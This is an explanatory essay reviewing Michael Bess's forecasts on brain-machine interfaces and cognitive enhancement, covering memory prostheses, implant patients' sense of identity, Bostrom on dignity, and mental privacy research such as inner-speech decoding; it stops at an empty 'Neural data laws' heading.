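# Michael Bess on brain-machine interfaces, cognitive enhancement and merging human minds with AI

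## What Bess expects brain devices and cognitive enhancers to do

Michael Bess is a historian at Vanderbilt University who studies how new technologies change societies. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1989 and has taught at Vanderbilt ever since. His earlier books, listed in Kuryla's *Long May We Run* (2016), cover peace activists in the nuclear age, the French environmental movement and the moral choices of the Second World War. In October 2015, Beacon Press published his *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, titled *Make Way for the Superhumans* in Britain. The book is about bioenhancement, Bess's word for using drugs, devices or genetics to raise human traits rather than to heal. In it, he looks ahead to the middle decades of this century and argues that society is "dangerously unprepared" for what is coming. According to Kirkus Reviews, the forecasts fill only about the first 70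 pages, and the rest of the book discusses their consequences.

### Three families of enhancement

In *Welcome to the Future*, a magazine adaptation of the book, Bess (2016) sorts bioenhancement into drugs, bioelectronics and genetics. Drugs are already in use. He expects major advances within 10 to 20 years, or roughly 2025 to 2035, in bioelectronics, his term for electrical, prosthetic or computing devices that connect directly with the brain or senses. He puts large genetic changes at least 20 years away. Within genetics, he has the most hope for epigenetic methods, which would switch genes on or off without altering the DNA itself, because an adult could choose such changes and later undo them. As an example of what genes can do, he cites a 1999 experiment in which the Princeton neuroscientist Joe Tsien raised the activity of one gene, NR2B, in mice, and the animals did five times better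 on tests of learning and memory. Bess sees no reason to expect the same in humans soon.

Most of the scientists and doctors who build these tools say they want to heal the sick, not redesign people. Bess believes them but thinks their intentions make little difference, because a tool that repairs a function can usually also be used to enhance it. Nearly all his forecasts about the brain depend on healthy people using tools that were developed for patients.

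According to Brian Clegg's review for Pop Science Books, Bess divides change into long structural processes, short structural processes and conjectural ones, so that readers can tell a well-grounded prediction from a guess. Clegg liked the scheme but thought Bess read too much into past forecasts that came true, many of which were probably lucky. He expected many of the book's predictions to fail.

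### Why "enhancement" resists definition

In December 2008 the journal *Nature* published an article by Henry Greely and colleagues in favour of letting healthy adults use cognitive enhancers, meaning drugs or devices that improve memory, attention or reasoning. They put such drugs in the same general category as education, good health habits and information technology, as ways people try to improve themselves. Bess rejects this in *Appendix A*, one of the book's online supplements. He argues that by this reasoning a peanut butter sandwich and an artificial hippocampus are the same kind of thing, since both help a person to think. He says a Boeing 747 differs from a pogo stick even though both get you off the ground. He objects to the argument but says he supports freer access to these drugs "somewhat ambivalently".

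Bess's own definition of an enhancement is broad, covering any intervention meant to change a person's traits by adding qualities or capabilities that nobody would otherwise have expected in that person. The change can be tiny (a zinc lozenge) or enormous (infrared vision). It can strengthen a trait the person has, add one that other people have, or add one that no human has ever had, such as skin that photosynthesises. The benefit may be mainly competitive, as with steroids in weightlifting, or mainly for the person's own sake, as with a drug that leaves someone calmer.

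Bess then considers the usual ways of drawing a tighter line and finds that each fails. "Normal" function varies with time and place. At five feet eleven, he kept hitting his head on doorways in the Doge's palace in Venice, where he would once have been considered a giant. "Natural" function hardly exists any more, because people have altered the world from the ozone layer to the enzymes in their own livers. Bess gives the most attention to the contrast between treatment and enhancement, using a case from the bioethics literature. Two ten-year-old boys will both grow to five feet three, one because a brain tumour left him without enough growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. A doctor who treats disease but refuses to enhance must give the hormone to the first boy and deny it to the second, though both face the same stigma and lost chances. Bess calls that unfair, but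 he still thinks the distinction is useful in clear cases, such as mending a broken arm versus installing one that throws a ball 300 yards.

Bess's definition covers much of what he wanted to keep apart from brain implants, a problem he does not address. A university course, for example, also changes a person's traits by design and adds capabilities that nobody would otherwise have expected. He insists that implants are qualitatively different from such things, as a jet is from a pogo stick, but his definition does not include that difference.

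In the appendix, Bess also gives his clearest statement of the step from treating patients to enhancing healthy people: "Where we can heal, we can also tweak, boost, augment." An interface that lets a stroke patient run a computer by thought, he writes, could readily let a healthy person run a car or a warplane. This is reasonable as a point about technique, because the hardware doesn't depend on the user being ill. But only experiments can show whether it does anything useful for an undamaged brain.

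### Drugs made for deficits

Drugs are the clearest case of treatments for patients spreading to healthy people. Companies developed the first "smart pills" to treat narcolepsy, extreme restlessness and an inability to stay focused, and people with none of these problems began to take them. Bess cites an informal 2008 poll of *Nature* readers in which a fifth of the 1,400 respondents said they used drugs such as Ritalin (a stimulant) or Provigil (modafinil, which promotes wakefulness) to improve their mental performance, many of them daily or weekly. He compares this with competitive sport, where dopers and regulators have battled for years with no end in sight.

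The poll is weak evidence about how widely the drugs are used, because the readers who answered had chosen to, and it is no evidence about whether they work. Testing whether they work would take trials that randomly give healthy volunteers either the drug or a dummy pill, without telling them which, and then have them all sit the same tests. Bess cites no such trial in the appendix or the magazine article. In the article he writes, carefully, that the drugs seem to boost people's "perceived cognitive ability", and a tired student who feels sharper on modafinil may not be reasoning any better.

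Bess expects much more from later drugs. Beacon Press advertises the book with the prospect of chemical or bioelectronic enhancement roughly equal to "doubling or tripling IQ scores". As Bess's own appendix helps to show, the figure has little meaning, because test designers fix the average at 100 for each generation. A score therefore ranks a person against others and does not measure a quantity of intelligence that one could triple. In an interview with Kuryla, Bess named *Limitless*, a film about a pill that hugely increases mental ability, as his favourite film on the subject. He said that once somebody had dealt with the side effects, users of such a drug would soon rule the world and everyone else "won't stand a chance". That follows if the drug exists, but the popularity of Ritalin does not make such a drug more likely.

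### How a brain-machine interface works

A brain-machine interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a fine electrode close to a neuron can detect. Reading these spikes produces a list of which neurons fired and when.

Decoding comes next. While the electrodes record, the person does something the researchers already know about, such as trying to move a hand or looking at a picture of a tool. Engineers then fit a statistical model that links the firing patterns to the movement or the picture. They can then use the model to guess from new spikes what the person intends or sees. If the guess is a movement, the computer sends it as a command to a cursor, a robotic arm or a wheelchair.

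Some devices also stimulate the brain, sending small pulses of current back through electrodes to make neurons fire. Doctors have long done a simple version of this in deep brain stimulation, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a 2017 meeting on that technique, explains that ordinary stimulators deliver a fixed pattern to their target, whereas a memory prosthesis computes its pattern from the brain's own activity and tries to restore a missing signal.

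### Berger's hippocampal prosthesis

Bess's main example of a device for the mind is the work of Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC) who set out to build "replacement parts for the brain". Berger chose the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain that turns short-term experiences into lasting memories. Signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. If damage cuts that path, new memories do not form. Berger wanted to use a computer to carry the signal across the gap.

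The computer therefore has to predict what CA1 would have done, given what CA3 is doing. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, lists the parts of the model, which for a single CA1 neuron come down to a sum and a threshold:

w = u + a + ε, and the neuron fires when w ≥ θ.

Here u is the effect of the spikes arriving from CA3, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own last spike, ε is random noise, w is the resulting voltage and θ is the level at which the neuron fires. The model does not describe what a memory is about. In USC's *Brain prosthesis aims to provide breakthrough for people struggling with memory loss*, Berger compared the task to translating from Spanish to French without understanding either language.

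In 2006 Berger's group had a chip that could restore electrical processing across gaps in rats' hippocampal tissue. By 2011 they had tested the device in live rats, which remembered only when it was switched on. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with a damaged path scored over 90% correct on a memory task with the device and under 50% without it. Bess reported that Berger believed the first human trials might take place around 2025. *Prostheses for the will*, a 2014 paper, suggested that such devices might be ready for human brains sooner, within five years.

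Human tests began in 2016, the year Bess's article appeared. The researchers used electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures. Hampson, Song and colleagues published the first results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) explains the procedure. Eight patients looked at a simple image, waited, and picked it out from four or five others while the team recorded their neurons. The USC engineers worked out the firing pattern that went with correct answers, and the team played that pattern back into each patient's hippocampus during new trials. Scores rose by 37% over baseline. In a harder test, with photographs the patients had seen up to 75 minutes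 before, scores rose by 35%.

These are relative gains, and the next study shows what such gains mean in absolute terms. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 25 patients, grouped by history of head injury. Patients without one recognised 70.6% of images without stimulation and 81.1% with it, a rise of about ten percentage points, or 14.8% in relative terms. The two groups with head injuries gained 15.8% and 14.1%. However, one version of the method used a separate pattern for each category of picture, and stimulation always made memory worse for buildings. The researchers judged that category badly designed and left it out of the analysis, which can only have made the result look better.

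*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) kept images of buildings in its analysis, and its results are much less clear. The team tested 14 patients, at least 12 of whom had also been in the 2022 analysis, on five categories of image. Stimulation significantly improved memory in 9 of the 67 combinations of patient and category and significantly worsened it in 5. When the team deliberately used the pattern for the wrong category, memory still improved in 7 combinations and worsened in 9, so the patterns were not nearly as specific as the theory requires. Each patient had only six or seven correctly matched trials per category, and the team put the statistical power at about 10%, meaning the study had roughly a one in ten chance of detecting a real effect. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's announcement,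 *Neural Prosthetic Device Can Help Humans Restore Memory* (2024), reported a noticeable difference in about 22% of cases, a figure that includes both improvements and declines.

For Bess's purposes, the most telling result in that study is the difference between patients with impaired memory and those with intact memory. Of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five improved in at least one category. None of the four patients with intact memory who received the same treatment improved in any. The groups were tiny, and the 2022 averages included some people with normal memory, so this does not prove that the method is useless to a healthy brain. But it is what one would expect if the device works by restoring a signal that an undamaged hippocampus already carries.

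Researchers tried the code in people nine years before the date Berger gave for a trial, but by the end of 2025 no one was living with an artificial hippocampus, so whether he was right depends on what counts as a trial. USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* (2024) explains that the patients' electrodes were removed when their epilepsy monitoring ended, and that the model ran on external hardware connected by a cable. Berger's former student Dong Song, who now leads the work at USC, told Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer's to PTSD*, that some patients might see meaningful improvement within five to ten years. A rival company, Nia Therapeutics, may reach patients first. Law (2026), in *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light*, describes its implant, which monitors 60 channels and stimulates the brain when it is storing memories poorly.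 In an earlier study, this approach improved recall by 19% in epilepsy patients with a history of serious brain injury. As of March 2026, the company had tested the implant itself in sheep and planned to apply later in the year to try it in people.

### Machines controlled by thought

Bess imagines a wider range of devices in 2050 or 2075. People might hear what dogs or moths hear, or handle objects on another continent and feel them as if they were within arm's reach. A skullcap with a two-way channel to the brain might put its wearer inside a virtual workspace, where the machine would pick up an imagined picture, project it and respond to it. He also foresees direct links between brains. In a 2016 interview with Vox, quoted at length in Afflictor's *What's Happening Is Bigger Than Any One Of Us*, he said that "Google being accessible by thought" was less far-fetched than people assume.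 He thought that in 30 or 40 years a device worn outside the skull might let people connect with all kinds of machines and control them from a distance.

Surgical implants have brought quick progress in control by thought. In early 2024 Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man and the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, used it to move a cursor, browse the web and play games. By July 2026 a trial participant was driving an electric wheelchair forwards, backwards and round corners, according to a Chinese overview of the company, 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026). Speech has advanced too. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, reports that people are using implants at home to communicate at close to the speed of ordinary conversation. In a narrow sense, then, somebody reached a search engine by thought more than twenty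 years before Bess's date. But Arbaugh only pointed and clicked. He still read the pages with his eyes, and a healthy person could do the same with a mouse and no operation.

That may be why brain implants have not yet moved on to healthy users. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, one of device control for people with quadriplegia and one for people with severe speech impairment, and a planned third for people with severe vision impairment. Being able to control a cursor is worth brain surgery to someone who has lost the use of their hands, but a healthy buyer would want an implant to do something they can't already do with their hands, eyes and a phone.

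Some specialists expect such a thing on about Bess's schedule. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement* forecasts implants with 10,000 electrodes in five years and up to 50,000 in ten. GESDA is a Geneva foundation, and the Stanford neurosurgeon Jaimie Henderson chairs its panel on the subject. The outlook expects cognitive enhancement only in 25 years, with interfaces of millions of electrodes across the whole brain. The memory experiments of 2024 could stimulate through 16 channels at most. The outlook also lists materials as a serious obstacle, because present implants are rigid while brain tissue is soft and moves, and regulators take a long time to approve anything new.

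Bess's skullcap would avoid the surgery, and researchers' tests on healthy people have also used devices outside the head. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a 2019 review, collects many studies in which magnetic or weak electrical stimulation through the scalp improved learning or memory in both healthy volunteers and patients. The benefit lasted four to six weeks in some of them, but other studies had conflicting results, and the review describes the evidence on how long the gains last as mixed.

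## Identity, authenticity and the line between person and product

Bess judges an enhancement by whether it helps a person to flourish, not simply by whether it works. He assesses this using ten goods that he calls flourishing factors. In *Rationale for List of Ten "Flourishing Factors" in Chapter 6*, another of the book's online appendices, he explains where they came from.

### The ten flourishing factors

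Bess started with two lists. The psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman had catalogued 24 strengths of character, such as curiosity, bravery and kindness, under six virtues. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had named ten capabilities, among them bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Bess thought the lists complemented each other, because the psychologists describe what promotes flourishing and Nussbaum describes what it requires. He merged entries that overlapped, so the psychologists' "humanity" and Nussbaum's "affiliation" became interpersonal connectedness. When only one list included something important, he gave it a new heading. Life, health and bodily safety, which only Nussbaum includes, became security.

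Six of the resulting factors concern the individual: security, dignity, autonomy, personal fulfilment, authenticity and the pursuit of practical wisdom. The other four concern society: fairness, interpersonal connectedness, civic engagement and transcendence. Bess admits that he made many "judgment calls" and invites readers to suggest changes.

Authenticity matters a great deal for brain devices, but it has little basis in Bess's scheme. Neither of the original lists has an entry by that name. Bess fills the heading with two of the psychologists' groups, wisdom and courage, and also puts both under personal fulfilment, along with several other things. In the scheme, then, everything that makes a life authentic also makes it fulfilling, so authenticity adds nothing of its own. The appendix does not include the usual meaning of the word, that a person's feelings and traits are really theirs,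 though the strength called integrity comes close.

Bess discusses dignity in a separate appendix, *The Concept of Human Dignity*. Drawing on earlier writers, he says that dignity has no degrees, that only human persons have it, and that they all have it in full. Nobody can lose it, and people must not be treated as mere means to somebody's end. This is hard to reconcile with his list of factors, where he makes dignity depend on things people have in different amounts, such as political rights, property and leadership. And if dignity never varies, it is not obvious how the concept can help anyone choose between two implants.

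### How a person might become a product

*Why upgrading your brain could make you less human* (2017) gives Bess's fullest account of his worry that enhancement could turn people into products. He points out that enhancements are things people buy. Some will be better and more expensive than others, some will carry prestige, and all of them will go out of date. But a brain implant, unlike a car, changes its owner's memory, abilities or temperament, which are part of who she is. Bess expects people who are used to comparing products to start comparing the owners in the same way. They will come to treat a person as a commodity, seeing her as the sum of her modified and unmodified traits and forgetting that she has a worth that doesn't depend on how well she performs.

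Today, for example, somebody might say that Sara is disappointed with the performance of her new brain implant. Bess expects people to rate Sara herself instead, saying that her upgrade was pretty good but Alice "still ran circles around her".

Bess's claims that enhancements will be products and will change their owners are hard to dispute. His claim that people will go from rating implants to rating each other is a forecast, and his only support for it is that advertising and social media already push people to compare themselves with others. People have always ranked each other by performance, but they can do so without ranking human worth. Most football supporters, for example, still believe that a bad striker matters as much as a person as a good one does. Bess concedes that the blurring of person and product is already widespread, so his argument depends on how much worse implants would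 make it, and he has no way of measuring that.

Bess made a somewhat different argument in *Technology Is Changing What It Means To Be Human*, a 2018 Vox interview with Illing. He worried that genetic engineering would produce people "tailored to particular purposes", as products are. This worry applies much better to a child whose parents chose her traits than to an adult who buys an implant for herself. Bess seems to agree. In the earlier interview that Afflictor excerpts, he said that shaping someone before birth takes away their autonomy, and contrasted this with a 21-year-old who learns about the options and chooses thoughtfully.

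In the magazine adaptation of his book, Bess raised a separate worry, that some enhancements would give such fine control over feelings that they could turn people into "emotional puppets". He told Illing that people might become "marionettes of our own moment-to-moment experience". He does not set out his reasoning, but it is probably something like this. Feelings normally respond to what happens to a person, who cannot simply choose different ones. With a precise enough device, she could feel whatever she wished at that moment, but she could no longer learn anything about her life from her feelings. Her passing wishes would control her emotions, so she would be both puppet and puppeteer. Control by an employer or a manufacturer would be a more familiar kind of unfreedom.

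These passages mix several harms that can occur separately. One is harm to identity, in the everyday sense of recognising oneself. In The Common Reader's *Viral Frankenstein*, Bess imagines someone taking a prescribed pill and finding that "the familiar contours of our identity melt away". He told Illing that he does not object to people changing over the centuries, only to changes so fast and deep that they cause "existential chaos". Whether someone literally survives having their mind moved to a machine is a separate question. Authenticity suffers if a feeling belongs to the device more than to the person, autonomy if the person no longer governs their own choices, and dignity if others treat them as a thing. For example, an army that ordered a soldier to take a courage implant would violate his autonomy even if he felt entirely himself afterwards, while a woman who freely chose the same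 implant might no longer know herself.

### A device for setting moods

A device that lets its owner choose a mood is a good test of the ten factors because the remark about puppets seems to describe such a device. Doctors can already alter moods with electricity, though crudely. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, report that the treatment generally reduces depression and anxiety, but that stimulating one part of its usual target for Parkinson's disease can cause a period of abnormally high mood, which doctors can usually end by changing the settings. An experimental implant described in Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression* interrupts brain activity linked to one patient's low mood. Both treat illness, whereas Bess has in mind a healthy person choosing feelings at will.

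Suppose a man has such a device and his brother dies. He sets it to keep him calm and cheerful and goes back to work the next morning. Autonomy seems to count in favour of this, since he chose it freely. So does personal fulfilment, at least for a while, because Bess includes hope and humour in it. Authenticity, in the ordinary sense, counts against it, since the man's cheerfulness has nothing to do with what has happened to him. Interpersonal connectedness suffers if his brother's widow needs someone to grieve with, although the same device could make a short-tempered father patient with his children. Practical wisdom counts on both sides, because Bess includes in it both self-regulation, which the device supplies instantly, and perspective, which people often gain from going through a loss. Security depends on whether the implant is safe and its maker stays in business. Dignity is unaffected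 if it really has no degrees.

Bess's appendix doesn't explain how to combine the ten factors into a judgment. He doesn't weight or rank them, or set a minimum for any of them. A reader who cares most about autonomy can therefore approve of the device by citing the same factors that a reader who cares most about authenticity cites to condemn it. The list is still useful as a checklist, since a man thinking only about his own pain might otherwise forget the widow.

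In the 2017 essay, Bess suggests the simpler test of asking what an enhancement would contribute to the buyer's overall quality of life, rather than what it would let the buyer do. The owner has to make that judgment, and a mood device interferes with it, because someone who has set himself to be content will probably be content with the setting. Bess partly answers this problem by recommending that people regularly imagine their lives without their enhancements, to see what they lose by having them. The owner of a mood device could go further and switch it off for a week before deciding whether to keep it, though he might not want to.

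### Bostrom on dignity and chosen traits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered the best-known appeals to dignity years before Bess's book came out. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have far more of than others. Bostrom argues that posthumans, beings with much greater capacities than any present human, could have both.

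Bostrom was responding to writers who wanted broad bans on enhancement. Leon Kass had predicted that mastery over human nature would reduce man to a "contented cow", and had cited *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that the people in that novel are not enhanced, since their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. Francis Fukuyama had feared that giving up the idea of a special human dignity would endanger the equal status of ordinary people. Bostrom answers that there is no fixed amount of moral status to share out. Western societies have extended it to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no reason why extending it to posthumans should diminish anyone else's.

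This exposes a gap in Bess's account. He attributes dignity only to human persons and does not allow degrees of it, yet he expects some people to enhance themselves until others no longer recognise them as clearly human. His definition leaves it uncertain whether those people would still have dignity. He could close the gap by adopting Bostrom's wider notion of dignity, and he would lose little. His argument about products would survive, because it depends on people forgetting that Sara has dignity, not on her lacking it. Bostrom accepts that discrimination for or against modified people could become a serious problem. He recommends education and persuasion, which is not far from Bess's advice to reject any philosophy that reduces a person to a set of traits. The history Bostrom cites shows that societies can widen their respect, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that they will.

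If nobody can lose dignity or have less of it, as Bess holds, it is unclear how any technology could erode it. In his appendix, Bess writes that when people say an act robs a woman of her dignity, they mean that it is an affront to her worth, not that her worth is gone. A society full of implants could therefore commit more such affronts without reducing anyone's dignity. This answers the objection but narrows the argument. If the wrong lies in how people talk about Sara, dignity gives others a reason to watch how they treat her, but it gives her no reason to refuse the implant.

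Bess could add that people sometimes affront their own dignity. Bostrom (2008) explains in *Dignity and Enhancement* that Kant believed this and held that people should never treat themselves merely as tools. A clerk who gets an implant only to process insurance claims faster may be treating himself that way, but so may a clerk who ruins his health with overtime.

In the same essay, Bostrom makes a more serious challenge to the worry about authenticity. He imagines a person who stays calm under stress because she takes Paxil, an antidepressant that also relieves anxiety. Bostrom thinks the calm is more her own if the drug is always available to her, if she uses it consistently, and if taking it was her own choice and fits her deepest wishes and her picture of herself. He then compares someone born calm with someone who became calm through years of psychological effort. The second person's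 calm seems in a way more her own, because her choices produced it. Bostrom reasons that a trait someone deliberately acquires through technology could likewise be more authentic than an inborn one, provided that it lasts as long and fits as well with the rest of the person.

This argument works well against anyone who thinks that authentic means natural, but Bess's example of the 21-year-old suggests he doesn't think that. The mood device does badly by Bostrom's standards, because an owner who changes his temperament from hour to hour has no lasting trait to call his own. Bostrom also says there is nothing dignified about taking a cognitive enhancer to follow fashion or because of slick advertising, and Bess expects people to buy under those conditions. The two men disagree less about what makes a trait one's own than about how most people will choose. Bostrom says nobody has the theory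 or the data to predict the social effects, and Bess has not supplied either.

Bostrom's essay also draws a distinction that would help Bess with the bereaved man. Some emotions can be right or wrong for the occasion, as anger is wrong when there is nothing to be angry about, but Bostrom doubts that any one general level of cheerfulness is correct. On this view, a device that made a gloomy man more cheerful overall might leave him just as authentic, so long as he still grieved for his brother. A device that cancelled the grief would take something from him, and engineers may find it hard to raise his general mood without doing that.

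### What people with implants report

Studies conflict on whether deep brain stimulation changes personality, even though surgeons have implanted stimulators for decades. An earlier review, also called *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016), describes two studies by the same researchers. In one, personality traits improved in 35% of patients and got worse in another 35%. In the other, which used a different test, traits did not change.

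Interviews give more detail but are no more conclusive. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family members described people becoming impulsive, irritable or withdrawn, and one carer described a man who had started to cry at films. Some of these changes passed within months and others lasted. Some of them exaggerated traits that had already developed during the illness, which makes the cause hard to identify. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, clinicians stress that Parkinson's disease damages brain regions involved in motivation, judgement and emotional control, so it can alter personality on its own. Patients' own accounts may not be enough to settle the question, since Sremic and colleagues note that carers often see the changes more clearly.

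Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder may be intended to change the person. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* dismisses much of the ethical debate about personality as speculation and argues that patients freed from their obsessions can act more in line with what they want. *Becoming more oneself?*, which reports interviews with 18 such patients, also discusses the difficulty of defining personality change in someone with a psychiatric disorder. For Bess, this means that electrical stimulation probably alters some people's personalities, that nobody knows how often, and that the person may regard the result as a recovery. None of this evidence comes from healthy volunteers, who would not be recovering a self they had lost to illness.

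For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen Australians who had tried an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity but did not stimulate it. Software learned each patient's warning signs, and a handheld unit alerted the patient when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe.

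Four of the six patients felt more confident, and one ignored the device's signals. Patient 3 became depressed. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it did not exist, which was impossible with a device that was "always beeping and always red". Patient 6 felt the device was alien at first, but said that in time "it was me, it became me", and that with it she had found herself.

Six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is, and Patient 3 had been depressed before. *Narrative Devices* points out that Gilbert's team counted only these two reactions as changes in the sense of self, and argues that the team defined such changes too narrowly. By contrast, The Day quotes Judy Illes, one of Gilbert's co-authors, as saying that she does not believe such interventions "change who a person is". Even so, the two patients are a problem for any simple theory of authenticity. Both had volunteered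 for the implant, so choosing a device does not guarantee that its effects will feel like one's own. Those effects can also feel like one's own even though the device is artificial. But that feeling may be misleading. Patient 6 also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert's team treated as a distorted view of her abilities.

downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells the story of Rita Leggett, who was 49 when she joined the trial and had had epilepsy since birth. Her remarks to Gilbert, as quoted by jmason.ie (2024), are so close to Patient 6's that the two are very probably the same woman, and the accounts should count as one case. She described herself and the device as having bonded instantly and become one. In 2013 its maker, the Seattle company NeuroVista, ran out of money, and the advice to participants was to have their implants taken out. The BMJ medical ethics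 blog calls Leggett's operation unwanted and explains that trial agreements do not usually cover the upkeep of an implant after the trial ends. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on interviews with one participant over six years, reports that she gained a sense of agency with the device and suffered lasting trauma once it was gone. According to the paper, no one had reported such a case before.

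Leggett's loss supports Bess's point that enhancements are products. She had come to rely, for part of her sense of who she was, on a product that a company could no longer afford to support. Bess had predicted a different harm, that people would compare users with one another and forget that they were persons, and this did not happen to her. Her case makes a stronger argument than Bess's own because it doesn't depend on a forecast about how people will talk. It also concerns security and autonomy more than dignity.

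Whether the surgeons removed part of Leggett's mind depends on whether a mind can extend into a device. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, examine the case under both views to decide what the sponsors of a trial owe its participants. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, approach the question through property law. They argue that, on many accounts, an implant that works as part of the brain becomes part of the body, and that nobody has been legally able to own another person's body since the abolition of slavery. A manufacturer would then have no right to control a device inside a customer's head, or to charge her a monthly subscription for her own abilities. Such a rule might have let Leggett refuse to return the implant, but she would still have needed someone to maintain it.

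## Shared thoughts, mental privacy and social division

A company that kept an implant like Leggett's running would also receive whatever the implant recorded. Bess wants people to defend their mental privacy, meaning control over who can obtain information about their thoughts, feelings and brain activity. *A Legal Futurism Treasure Chest* (Ruhl, 2016), a review by a law professor who is Bess's friend and colleague at Vanderbilt, lists this as one of seven key challenges in Bess's book, along with radical inequality.

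### Thoughts shared by choice

The publisher's page for Bess's book describes direct communication between brains as "a new dimension of sharing and intimacy". In the magazine adaptation, Bess expects people to connect "in seamless webs of direct interactivity" and notes that laboratories are also working on devices to monitor or even manipulate states of mind. Messerly (2016), in *Review of Michael Bess', Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, lists the monitoring and sharing of intimate thoughts among the problems for identity that the book raises.

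Bess says little in his essays and interviews about how the intimacy and the loss of privacy are connected, but the connection is easy to infer. A nightmare described in words loses its pictures and most of its fear. A direct channel might carry both. But the legal scholar Nita Farahany argues in a book chapter, Macmillan's *The Last Fortress*, that what people choose not to share may matter more than what they share. Suppose a woman tells her husband that she once thought of leaving him. He may value the confession partly because she could have kept quiet. If he read the same fact from her brain, he would know as much, but she would not have confided in him. And once most couples had opened such a channel, a partner who kept hers closed would seem to be hiding something.

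### Commands, inner speech and moods

People often use "mind reading" to mean several different things. The simplest is detecting a command the user is trying to send. When Noland Arbaugh moved a cursor with his Neuralink implant, he wanted the software to detect the movement he intended. A decoding mistake would send the cursor to the wrong place without revealing a secret.

Inner speech is the silent voice people use to rehearse a reply or count their change. Decoding it comes much closer to reading private thoughts, though people also think in pictures and hunches they never put into words.

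Software can infer a mood or trait without the person sending a message, by looking for statistical signs that they are tired, anxious or bored. In TED's *Can AI read your mind?*, Farahany explains that the brain's electrical activity reflects happiness, sadness and a wandering mind as well as a wish to steer left or right. She is mainly concerned about the sensor-filled earbuds, watches and headsets that more and more people wear. She also discussed the subject on a Carnegie Council podcast. According to its summary, even limited brain data, combined with other data, can help someone manipulate a person's attitudes or state of mind.

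The crudest devices may therefore threaten the most people. Decoding inner speech well still requires surgery and the patient's help in training the software, but an employer could use a headband to look for boredom. The headband might often be wrong, but it could still harm a worker it marked as inattentive. Farahany expects many people to accept such devices anyway. In the same chapter, she describes one that resembles a smartwatch and reasons that people who gave Facebook large amounts of personal data would probably give up their brain privacy to type with their minds.

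### A test of inner speech

The best evidence on inner speech comes from a Stanford-led study in the journal *Cell*, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz and colleagues, 2025). Its four participants had severe paralysis from motor neurone disease or a brainstem stroke. They already had tiny electrodes in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, including speech. Most speech implants require users to try to speak, which is slow and tiring for paralysed people. The researchers tested whether imagining the words would be enough.

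Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, only weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while software turned the signals into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the software got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the participant. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which is more than most people use, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

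The software could also pick up some words that nobody had asked the participants to say to themselves, when the task made those words predictable. It detected number words as participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and it recovered some of the directions when they memorised a sequence of arrows. But it could not follow a free train of thought. When the researchers gave open-ended prompts, such as asking participants to think of a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

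Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For implants that rely on attempted speech, they trained the software to treat inner speech as silence. For implants that rely on inner speech, they had the user unlock the device by imagining a phrase unlikely to come up by accident, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the software recognised more than 98% of the time. Both safeguards protect users from a device that decodes private inner speech by mistake. They offer much less protection against the device's manufacturer, because the electrodes keep recording even when the software is locked, and anyone with the recordings could decode them later with different software.

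### Messages between brains

Experiments on communication between brains have sent far less. Guernica's *Distant Brains* credits the neuroscientist Carlés Grau and his colleagues with the first conscious, noninvasive brain-to-brain communication between humans, reported in a 2014 paper. A sender in India imagined moving either hands or feet, and a cap of electrodes recorded each choice as a one or a zero. The digits went over the internet to France, where a magnetic pulse to the head made the receiver see a flash of light for one digit and nothing for the other. The researchers sent the words "hola" and "ciao" this way.

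In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang and colleagues connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two could see the whole screen and sent the third a yes or no on whether to turn the falling block. Five groups made the right move about 81% of the time. In both experiments, the flash meant only what the participants had agreed beforehand. Nobody received a feeling or a picture from anyone else's mind, so the intimacy in the publisher's description remains speculative.

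### Neural data laws

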